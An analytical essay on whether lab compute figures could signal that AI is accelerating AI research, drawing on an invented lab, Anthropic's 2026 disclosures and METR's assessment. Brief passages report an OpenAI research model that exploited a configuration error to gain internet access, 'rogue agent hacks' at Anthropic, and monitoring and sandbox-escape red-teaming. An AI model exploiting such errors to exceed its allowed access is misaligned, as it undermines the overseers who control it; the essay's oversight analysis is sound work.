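Total spending includes labour, compute and everything else. As AI takes over work that people used to do, money should move from wages to compute.

Suppose the invented lab's only other research cost is wages, at $300 million in the first quarter and $330 million in the second. Its research compute cost rose from $700 million to $1.1 billion, so the capital share rises from 70% to 77%, a small change for a lab whose internal inference more than tripled. The share would also have reached 77% if all the extra research compute had gone to pre-training, and 78% if the lab had changed nothing between quarters but its chip prices had risen by half. Chan and colleagues mention both problems, along with wasted compute, and suggest combining the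 capital share with metric 12 to separate spending on inference from spending on training.

Small rises in compute's share of a lab's spending can also hide large changes when the share is already high. A lab that goes from 90% to 95% more than doubles its compute spending per dollar of other spending, from $9 to $19. The ratio of compute to wages would show this change better.

The capital share could even stay flat during a real acceleration, as the Cobb-Douglas model predicts. It would rise only to the extent that the lab paid for agents instead of people. Agent usage relative to human labour costs, a narrower measure from OpenAI's November report, fits this case better. In the invented lab, spending on internal inference rises from $50 million to $180 million, or from 17% of wages to 55%.

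### Tokens, GPU-hours and dollars

A lab could report the same internal inference in any of three units, and they can disagree about whether it rose. The amounts in this table are invented:

| What changes | Tokens | GPU-hours | Dollars at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the same model twice as much | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Staff switch to a model that needs 3 times the chip time per token and costs 1.5 times as much | 1x | 3x | 1.5x |
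| The lab moves the model to chips that are twice as fast | 1x | 0.5x | 1x |
| The lab halves its API prices | 1x | 1x | 0.5x |

Token counts are the closest of the three to what agents do, but the amount of work done per token varies. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol outperforms earlier models with fewer tokens and at lower estimated cost, so staff who switched to it could get more done while using fewer tokens. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model with cheaper tokens needs more attempts or more human review to get a good result. Counting only output tokens, as OpenAI does when it compares departments, also misses most of the work of an agent that reads a long log and writes one line about it.

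A big advantage of GPU-hours over tokens is that a lab can add them to the GPU-hours it uses for training and experiments. But the lab has to convert them to H100-equivalents whenever its mix of chips changes.

Chan and colleagues would report metric 12 in FLOP. Experiments count for less in FLOP than in GPU-hours, because they use their chips less efficiently than large training runs do. In the invented lab's first quarter, experiments take 25% more chip time than pre-training. If pre-training runs at 35% utilisation and experiments at 15%, experiments do only about half as much arithmetic as pre-training. GPU-hours seem the better choice for measuring how a lab is using scarce chips.

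Dollars at API prices make it easy to compare the cost of agents with salaries. But API prices include a profit margin, and the lab can change them overnight. If a lab reported all three units, most of these shifts would be easy to spot.

### What counts as a surge?

A surge is growth in internal inference for research, or in experiment compute, that is well above the lab's own trend. Comparisons with total compute and with customer use then help to show whether the cause is research or just a bigger company. If the quantity goes from I₁ to I₂ in a quarter, three ratios capture this:

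- against its own trend: (I₂ ÷ I₁) ÷ the usual growth per quarter
- against total compute: (I₂ ÷ I₁) ÷ the growth of the total
- against customer use: (I₂ ÷ I₁) ÷ the growth of external inference

A result of 1 means nothing unusual. Suppose that the invented lab's internal inference had been doubling every quarter, and that its experiment compute had been growing 1.5-fold. The results for the second quarter are then:

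| | Internal inference | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Against its own trend | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Against total compute | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Against customer use | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Compute use surged for internal inference but not for experiments. Chan and colleagues set no threshold for either of their compute metrics, and a sensible one would depend on how much a lab's growth usually varies. If internal inference had grown between 1.7-fold and 2.3-fold in each of the past four quarters, 3.6-fold growth would be far outside the normal range. The same growth would mean very little at a lab where the figure had swung between 1.2-fold and 4-fold.

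Growth has to be compared with its trend first, because fast growth may be normal. The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months, an average of 10-fold a quarter, so a quarter of 3.6-fold growth would be a sharp slowdown. The other two comparisons can also miss a real surge. A lab that could buy all the chips it wanted might quadruple the compute it uses for experiments, training and serving customers all at once, which would leave every share and ratio unchanged.

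Choosing which trend to compare a rise with takes judgement. The median OpenAI researcher's compute use rose steeply to about $600 a day in August 2026 after a plateau, and compared with that plateau the rise is a sharp break. But in the chart that Willison describes, use had already tripled between April and June, from about $50 to $150 a day. If it had kept tripling every two months, it would have reached between $500 and $700 by late August, so the rise could also be a return to the earlier trend after an unusual July.

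How often a lab reports also matters. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI develops quickly, and even quarterly figures can hide a jump that monthly figures would show at once. If internal inference is steady until the last month of a quarter and then quadruples, the quarter's total is only double the previous quarter's, which is an ordinary result for the invented lab.

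Combining labs' figures can similarly hide a surge at one lab. Because compute data is sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that labs could report it to governments in confidence, potentially as industry-wide totals. If one of five equally large labs raised its internal inference 3.6-fold while the others grew 1.3-fold, the total would rise less than 1.8-fold, and readers could not tell that one lab had grown much faster than the rest.

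## What did the figures show as research at Anthropic sped up in 2026?

Anthropic provides the best test so far of whether compute figures could warn that AI research is accelerating. In September 2026 the company published a breakdown of its research compute, and seven weeks later METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

### One week in July

Anthropic published the breakdown on September 17, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate on slowing down. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company included compute because it shows where developers are focusing their efforts and because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which would make it useful for enforcing a slowdown. Anthropic expected its numbers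 to shift if labs agreed to slow down.

Anthropic estimated that from July 13 to 20, about 12% of its compute for AI research and development went to AI-driven research and about 6% went to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The two shares could overlap, because a safety project run by AI agents could count toward both.

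Anthropic warned that the 6% understates its safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. The 12% may likewise understate how much agents contribute, since they can do a lot of a lab's thinking while using few chips. If the 12% covers only the agents' own inference, the experiments they launch bring their total compute use above 12%, but if it includes those experiments, inference alone accounts for less than 12%.

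The figure also covers only one week, and allocations can swing sharply within a week, as OpenAI's did in August. A big pre-training run at Anthropic in mid-July would have lowered the AI-driven share, and the end of such a run would have raised it. With one observation, we can't tell whether 12% was normal or whether the share was rising.

### How much research Claude led

On the same day, Anthropic also published an estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

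IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic got the 26% figure in its title. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them the narrowest categories. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

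The levels come from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance, collaboration and leadership to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work Anthropic measured, and none of that work had reached full autonomy.

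The rise from under 1% to 26% partly reflects where the scale sets the threshold for "AI leads." If many tasks were just short of it in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved them all into that category within a few months. Claude both gathered the evidence and graded it, so any tendency to misjudge its own contribution would affect the result. A steady bias would distort the growth less than the share at any given time.

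If the share of work that Claude led grew by the same factor every month, from 1% in February to 26% in August, that factor was about 1.7 and the share in July was about 15%. That is close to the 12% share of compute, but the match could easily be a coincidence, because the 15% is a share of work and the 12% is a share of chip time.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse data. The benchmark scores included those of unreleased models,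 but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared two rates of growth:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

In one year, Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken an estimated 1.9 years at its old pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

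AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That fairly summarises the central estimate, but the estimate depends a lot on how one analyses the scores. METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

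METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which doesn't account for doubts about the method. The models now get close to full marks on many of the tests, which makes further gains hard to measure. The test tasks are also well specified, and METR is unsure how far the results apply to messier work.

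Anthropic's acceleration came on top of an earlier one across the industry. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's baseline begins at about the same time, so it already reflects the faster pace. Epoch AI notes that the earlier acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress without AI doing much of the research, so a doubling does not by itself show that research has been automated.

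METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace is 1.9, that would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7. METR thinks other factors influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

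### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed it. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

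Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to put it together. So the 80% is best read as the informed opinion of people who had seen more than anyone else outside the company. METR also disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR's willingness to criticise redactions could also affect its future access to companies.

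The assessment did not verify the compute breakdown from September. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

### Why released models showed less

The acceleration was much harder to see from outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same pace. He never found that view convincing, but he considers it a valid reading of the public data. Data from the internal models ruled it out, and the most recent of those models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

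A small example shows why the latest models matter. Suppose a lab's score had been rising by one point a month until October 2025. If the pace then doubled, the score would have risen 12 points by April 2026. It would also have risen 12 points if the old pace had continued and a single jump in April had added 6 points. By October 2026, the doubled pace would have given a total gain of 24 points and the single jump 18. Distinguishing the two therefore requires scores from models finished after April, and the newest of those models were still inside the lab.

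Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that labs run their models with far more compute than outsiders can, perhaps 10,000 times as much in his very loose estimate. The same model could therefore be more useful for research inside the lab than its public test scores suggest. Anthropic wrote in June that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development and that direct evidence has to come from within the labs.

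Revenue was a similarly unclear signal. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to four-fold a year and Anthropic's ten-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's had.

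Well-informed forecasters also underestimated the speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### How much faster were the researchers?

If progress doubled, the researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

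Her first step separates algorithms from training compute. Both contribute to progress, and by METR's account only the algorithms sped up. If algorithms normally account for a share s of progress, and they now improve m times as fast while training compute grows as before, the pace doubles when

s × m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1 ÷ s

If s is two-thirds, Greenblatt's figure, m is 2.5, and if s is a half, m is 3. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

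The second step estimates the increase in labour from the increase in algorithmic progress. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. If compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by a factor of m squared, which is 4 to 9.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that discovers things faster also runs out of easy discoveries faster, so it needs more and more help from AI to keep up the new pace. She thinks that after several months of this, the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold, though she calls the number very uncertain. Like Greenblatt's fourfold gain, it means that each researcher does everything faster, not that the lab has more researchers.

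Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x from internal models, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. This is weak support, though, because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys, as METR (2026) noted in a May review that cited its own earlier research.

Other estimates of the speed-up needed to double the pace of progress differ widely. In April, Greenblatt put it at around 5x, and he thought a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implied around 8x. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic as saying at the time that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which Greenblatt reads as about 40x. If progress has since doubled with staff reporting 12x, Anthropic's estimate was much too high, and the company was closer to a doubling in the spring than it believed.

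### Who gets the credit?

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than usual, whereas Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, assumes that it grew faster. He argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for testing their ideas, and that this compute caused part of the acceleration.

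He uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in research output (measured in logarithms) and compute for 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this gives:

- AI: 80 × 0.55 = 44 points
- added compute: 80 × 0.45 = 36 points
- everything else: 20 points

Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. METR also expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which he takes to mean that Anthropic can add more. The interviews give his argument some support. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said that code was no longer a bottleneck, and that only ideas and compute were.

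The weakest assumption is that Anthropic can buy or free up compute at a constant price. If each extra chip costs more than the last, Anthropic would add fewer of them, and AI would account for a larger share of the speedup. Tadepalli accepts this but calculates that the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute for AI's share to reach 80%. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with every doubling.

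Anthropic may have been unable to move compute into experiments as quickly as it wanted. For AI's share to be 80%, the company would have had to make less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe. *Anthropic is Winning*, a newsletter article, reports that the company meets every day to allocate compute, so it makes these decisions quickly, but it can only allocate the chips it has.

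Tadepalli also argues against defending the 80% by giving labour a much larger exponent than 0.55, because a company following the Cobb-Douglas model spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on staff than on research compute. That suggests a labour exponent below 0.55, which would reduce AI's share further.

Tadepalli himself suggests a more charitable reading, which is that METR may have counted the added compute as part of AI's effect. Without AI, Anthropic would have had no reason to add the compute, so all 80 points would disappear. With AI but without the added compute, 44 would remain. Both numbers can be right, but 80 is better for judging how dangerous the automation of research is, while 44 matters more for judging whether limiting compute would slow it down.

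In a note in *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson disagrees with Tadepalli and writes that growth in labour has accelerated but growth in compute has not. He thinks more labour has already made progress about twice as fast without hitting a compute bottleneck. In his view, this rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, though compute could still become one later. He also thinks some of the speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. If compute did stay on its old path, Tadepalli's 36 points cannot be attributed to faster compute growth.

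Data on experiment compute could largely settle whether research sped up because of labour alone or because labour and compute rose together. If research on algorithms is now going 2.5 times as fast, experiment compute would still be on trend in the first case, while in the second both labour and compute would be about 2.5 times their trend levels. Even rough quarterly figures would show a difference that large.

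A full adjustment seems unlikely because it would have required moving a very large number of chips to experiments. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending grows fourfold a year. If experiment compute normally grows at the same rate, being 2.5 times above trend means it grew tenfold in a year. If it started at a quarter of all compute, as in the invented lab, it would have ended above 60%, leaving a much smaller share for customers and final training runs. A partial adjustment is more plausible and would put AI's share between Tadepalli's 44 points and METR's 80.

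OpenAI's figures do not show experiments rising in step with agents either. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, treats the company's November report as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of tokens had risen roughly tenfold since July and lines of code about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 would expect a similar acceleration at OpenAI because its models are not far behind Anthropic's. The objection has some force, but a count of experiments does not measure their size, and OpenAI may organise its research differently.

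### Anthropic's own threshold

The dispute over credit has practical consequences, because Anthropic has written the distinction between AI and compute into its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to what its models can do, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, two conditions must hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to go twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
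2. The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR reviewed the report in May and agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. The evidence included a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and the summary of its results counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that could serve as more of a leading indicator.

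*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

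In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic told investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, reading METR's assessment alongside the policy, concludes that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

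A threshold of 2 is hard to apply when METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and a company that waits for a result clearly above 2 could wait a long time. Tadepalli's argument supports two readings of the second condition. If Anthropic added experiment compute because AI had made it worthwhile, one could attribute the acceleration to AI or to compute. The word "plausibly" seems to favour attributing it to AI, since nobody needs to prove how much each contributed. A company that preferred to attribute it to compute would need to publish its compute figures to defend that reading.

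### Would compute figures have warned anyone in time?

The sequence of events looks like this:

| When | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's progress starts to speed up, on METR's dating | November 5, 2026 |
| February 2026 | Claude leads under 1% of research work | September 17 |
| March | Staff report a fourfold gain in output with Mythos Preview | April |
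| July 13–20 | About 12% of research compute goes to AI-driven work | September 17 |
| August | Claude leads about 26% of research work | September 17 |
| August | The private risk report puts the speed-up just below 2 | November |
| August 12 to October 29 | METR carries out its assessment | November 5 |

The compute figure came out two months after the week it described and about eleven months after research had sped up. It preceded METR's estimate by seven weeks, but Anthropic had already said in its August risk report that research was speeding up, without giving any compute data. The rise in Claude-led work was also much more informative than the 12% in the September disclosure, because readers had nothing to compare the 12% with.

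Monthly figures would have been far more useful. We do not know how the AI-driven share of compute changed before July, but we can estimate it roughly from the share of work that Claude led. If that share grew steadily from 1% in February, it would have been about 1.7% in March, 3% in April and 5% in May. If Anthropic had published monthly figures like these with a one-month delay, outsiders could have seen a fivefold rise by the end of June, more than four months before METR's report.

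But even this series would not have shown the start of the acceleration. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, four months after it began, so AI-driven compute had probably not risen much by then. That fits METR's view that other factors played a part in late 2025. Compute figures could have served as a warning that AI was taking over the research, but probably not that progress had already begun to speed up for other reasons.

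Measures of internal AI use are useful as a warning because they change so much. The pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, but the interval around that estimate is still wide after a full year of data. The share of work that Claude led rose at least 26-fold in six months. A change that large is visible within two or three months, long before anyone could confirm a steeper trend in test scores. However, its size doesn't show how much faster progress will go. The rise at Anthropic accompanied a doubling in the pace of progress, while a tenfold rise in tokens at OpenAI accompanied almost no rise in experiments per researcher.

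Compute data did help explain the acceleration. Anthropic had shown METR internal data on training compute, so METR could say with confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The same kind of data on compute for experiments would have shown whether Tadepalli or Davidson is right, if METR had been free to publish it.

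## When would a surge mislead, and when would there be none?

At Anthropic, AI took over more of the research in 2026 as progress sped up, so monthly compute figures would probably have reflected the speedup. But compute use can jump for reasons unrelated to faster research, and research can speed up on the chips a lab already has.

### Surges without faster research

Labs are growing so quickly that almost every compute figure rises every quarter. Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 1.26-fold a quarter. A lab whose internal inference grows at that rate is only keeping up with chip sales.

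Chips also arrive in batches. The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a lab may get much of a year's new capacity when a single site opens. If it doesn't yet have enough customers or a training run ready to fill the site, it may well use the spare chips for experiments and internal agents. The ratio of internal to external inference would then jump too, even though it is meant to filter out company growth. The ratio would fall again once customers took over the chips, so the next quarter's figures would usually show that the jump was a false alarm.

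Safety measures also use inference. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. In August, the company extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and to all use of Astra with tools. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it also has teams of models try to break out of its research environments. If the invented lab introduced such monitoring in a quarter when its internal inference would otherwise have doubled, the figure would instead rise 2.4-fold, with no extra research.

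Newer models can also put more tokens into each task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models' test scores with the number of tokens they used, and found that on most tests the number of tokens a model could use before its score levelled off grew over time. Staff who give a new model the same tasks as the old one may therefore use far more inference. Some of the extra tokens will improve the work, but with diminishing returns, so the rise in tokens overstates the improvement.

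A small model that thinks for a long time can sometimes match a large one. In one of Ruiloba Portilla's comparisons, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 14 times as many tokens to get the same score on difficult science questions. A lab that moved its staff to such a model would report a large surge in tokens with no gain in ability. The surge in GPU-hours would be smaller, because a smaller model does less arithmetic per token.

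A lab can produce a surge by changing how it counts. Reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data both consist largely of running the model, so a lab could count them as inference. Suppose the invented lab decided in the second quarter to count 10 of its 22 units of post-training as inference. Its internal inference would go from 5 units to 28 instead of 18, although its chips were doing the same work.

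Synthetic data is a harder case than the others because it may speed up progress without any AI doing research. Ruiloba Portilla discusses philosopher Toby Ord's argument that a lab could spend a lot of inference on producing high-quality reasoning, train a better model on the results, and repeat the process with that model. The falling cost of inference makes this more practical, but we cannot tell from public data whether labs are doing it. A lab should therefore report the compute it uses to generate training data on a separate line.

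### Four thousand mathematics problems

In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This was a large internal use of AI by a frontier lab, but it was for mathematics rather than AI research.

A smaller run that summer gives a rough idea of the cost. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI set an internal version of Astra to work on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The company said it spent less than $2,000 on each, at the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. (As Willison points out, it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.)

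If all 4,000 problems had cost $2,000 each, the October run would have cost $8 million. The actual cost could be much lower, since most problems got only one prompt. The invented lab spent $180 million on internal inference in the second quarter, or about $14 million a week. An extra $8 million would raise the quarter's spending by only 4%, but if the whole run took place in one week, it would raise that week's spending by 58%.

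OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project may have used more compute than all 4,000 problems combined. Steinberger paid $18 an hour per agent if his agents ran around the clock. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes project cost about $16 million if its 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours. Adding that much would more than double the invented lab's internal inference for a week. Frequent reports reveal a real jump sooner, but they also make it much easier for a single project to set off a false alarm.

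The lab can easily tell these cases apart because it knows which team launched the agents. Outsiders could look at experiment compute, which a mathematics project leaves unchanged. This is inconclusive because a lab whose agents think more in order to experiment less would show the same pattern. The mathematics runs would be false alarms about AI research, but they were good evidence that OpenAI had a much stronger model than the public did.

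### A pause and a restart

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model had reached a public chatbot and that the pause also covered use of the models with tools. On October 23, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

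Suppose that a lab uses the same amount of compute on its best models every day, stops for the last 11 days of September and restarts on October 1. Its figures would then rise as follows:

| | October against September | Fourth quarter against third |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use returns to its old level | 1.6x | 1.1x |
| The lab also makes up the lost work in October | 2.2x | 1.3x |

None of this growth reflects faster research. Comparing October with August instead of September would remove the misleading growth in the first row and most of it in the second.

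But August was also an unusual month at OpenAI. After a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. An undisturbed baseline would have to come from June or early July, before the steep climb in agent use.

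Another lab could serve as a comparison if it had carried on as usual, but Anthropic had also paused some of its advanced training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) calls the company the second leading lab to disclose such a pause.

A pause can also hide a real surge. If the lab in the example had doubled its daily use on September 1, its September total would have been only 1.2 times August's, because it would have operated for 19 days instead of 31. Labs can avoid both mistakes by reporting use per day of operation and the dates of any pause.

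### Faster research without a surge

Cheaper inference can hide a large increase in how much work agents do. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a fixed set of tests falls about 73-fold a year, or 2.9-fold a quarter. At that rate, a lab could get almost three times as much work of the same standard each quarter for the same money. The estimate is very uncertain. A weighted average gives 27-fold a year if one extreme group of models is left out, and 32,000-fold if it is included. The saving inside a lab is likely to be smaller, because researchers usually want the best model available rather than a cheaper version of last year's.

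Better-designed experiments can have the same effect. If agents learned to get the same information from a test with a quarter of the compute, a lab could run four times as many tests without increasing its experiment compute. But small tests can undervalue ideas that help more at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A lab that tested it only at the smaller scale would have underestimated the gain by a factor of about four.

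Many labs may have no spare chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. When every chip is busy, a lab's total compute use cannot jump, and the lab can run more agents only by taking compute from other work. The share of compute going to each use would still change, unless research sped up because people and agents made better use of the same allocation.

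The price of compute might then rise even though the quantity could not. Todd argues that as AI improves, the price of a chip should move towards the value of the work AI can do on it. In spring 2026, renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour, and Todd estimates that it could run about ten GPT-5-level workers. Prices had historically fallen by around 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. Anyone can observe these prices, but customer demand also affects them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so a price rise may have little to do with research inside those labs.

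The acceleration compute figures are most likely to miss could also be the largest. Chan and colleagues warn that the relationship between their metrics and AI progress could be highly non-linear. AI might do almost all of the research while progress still depended on one thing only people could do, such as setting the direction. The metrics would then show a lot of automation while progress hardly sped up. If AI later learned to set the direction, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

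Compute use might not surge when AI takes over the last of a lab's research tasks. Going from 95% of tasks to 100% would be a tiny change compared with the rise from 1% to 26% at Anthropic. Choosing a research direction also takes few tokens compared with writing code or watching a run. High-level planning was a tiny share of OpenAI's agent tokens in August 2026, and it could stay tiny even if AI did all of it.

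Whether total compute would rise depends on what the agents had been doing before. If they had been idle until a person chose the next project, they would now run all the time, and compute use would surge. If the lab had kept them busy on less promising ideas, they would use the same chips for better ones, and there would be no surge. A lab short of chips is unlikely to leave them idle, so the second case seems more likely.

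Headcount might not reveal the change either. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable just before full automation, so a lab could still be hiring then. They suggest asking researchers how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching training runs and dividing compute between teams. Researchers could say whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Compute totals don't show this, but the answers are subjective, and labs would consider them highly sensitive.

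### How much should a surge change anyone's mind?

A signal is useful if it appears much more often when research is accelerating than when it is not. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that research at a lab accelerates markedly in 10% of quarters. A raw surge in compute appears in 80% of those quarters and in 30% of the others. The probability that research is accelerating, given a surge, is

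(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08 ÷ 0.35, or about 23%

In 1,000 quarters, 80 surges would come with an acceleration and 270 would not. Most accelerations would come with a surge, but more than three-quarters of surges would be false alarms, because quarters without an acceleration are much more common.

If a jump in the ratio of internal to external inference appears in 70% of accelerating quarters and 10% of others, the same calculation gives 0.07 ÷ 0.16, or about 44%. The ratio would miss more accelerations than the raw figure does, but it would be a better warning because it would give a third as many false alarms.

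| Signal | Probability of acceleration if it appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Raw surge in compute | 23% | 3% |
| Jump in internal-to-external ratio | 44% | 4% |

Someone who watched five labs for a year would see 20 quarters, with acceleration in two of them on average. The raw figure would give about five false alarms and the ratio about two.

A raw surge and a jump in the ratio both depend on internal inference, so the same mistake can cause both. Seeing both is therefore weaker evidence than two independent signals would be. If they were independent, seeing the surge as well as the jump would raise the probability from 44% to about 67%. If every jump in the ratio came with a raw surge, the probability would stay at 44%.

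If the starting probability were 30% instead of 10%, a raw surge would raise it to 53% and a jump in the ratio would raise it to 75%. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so 10% would probably be too low for that company.

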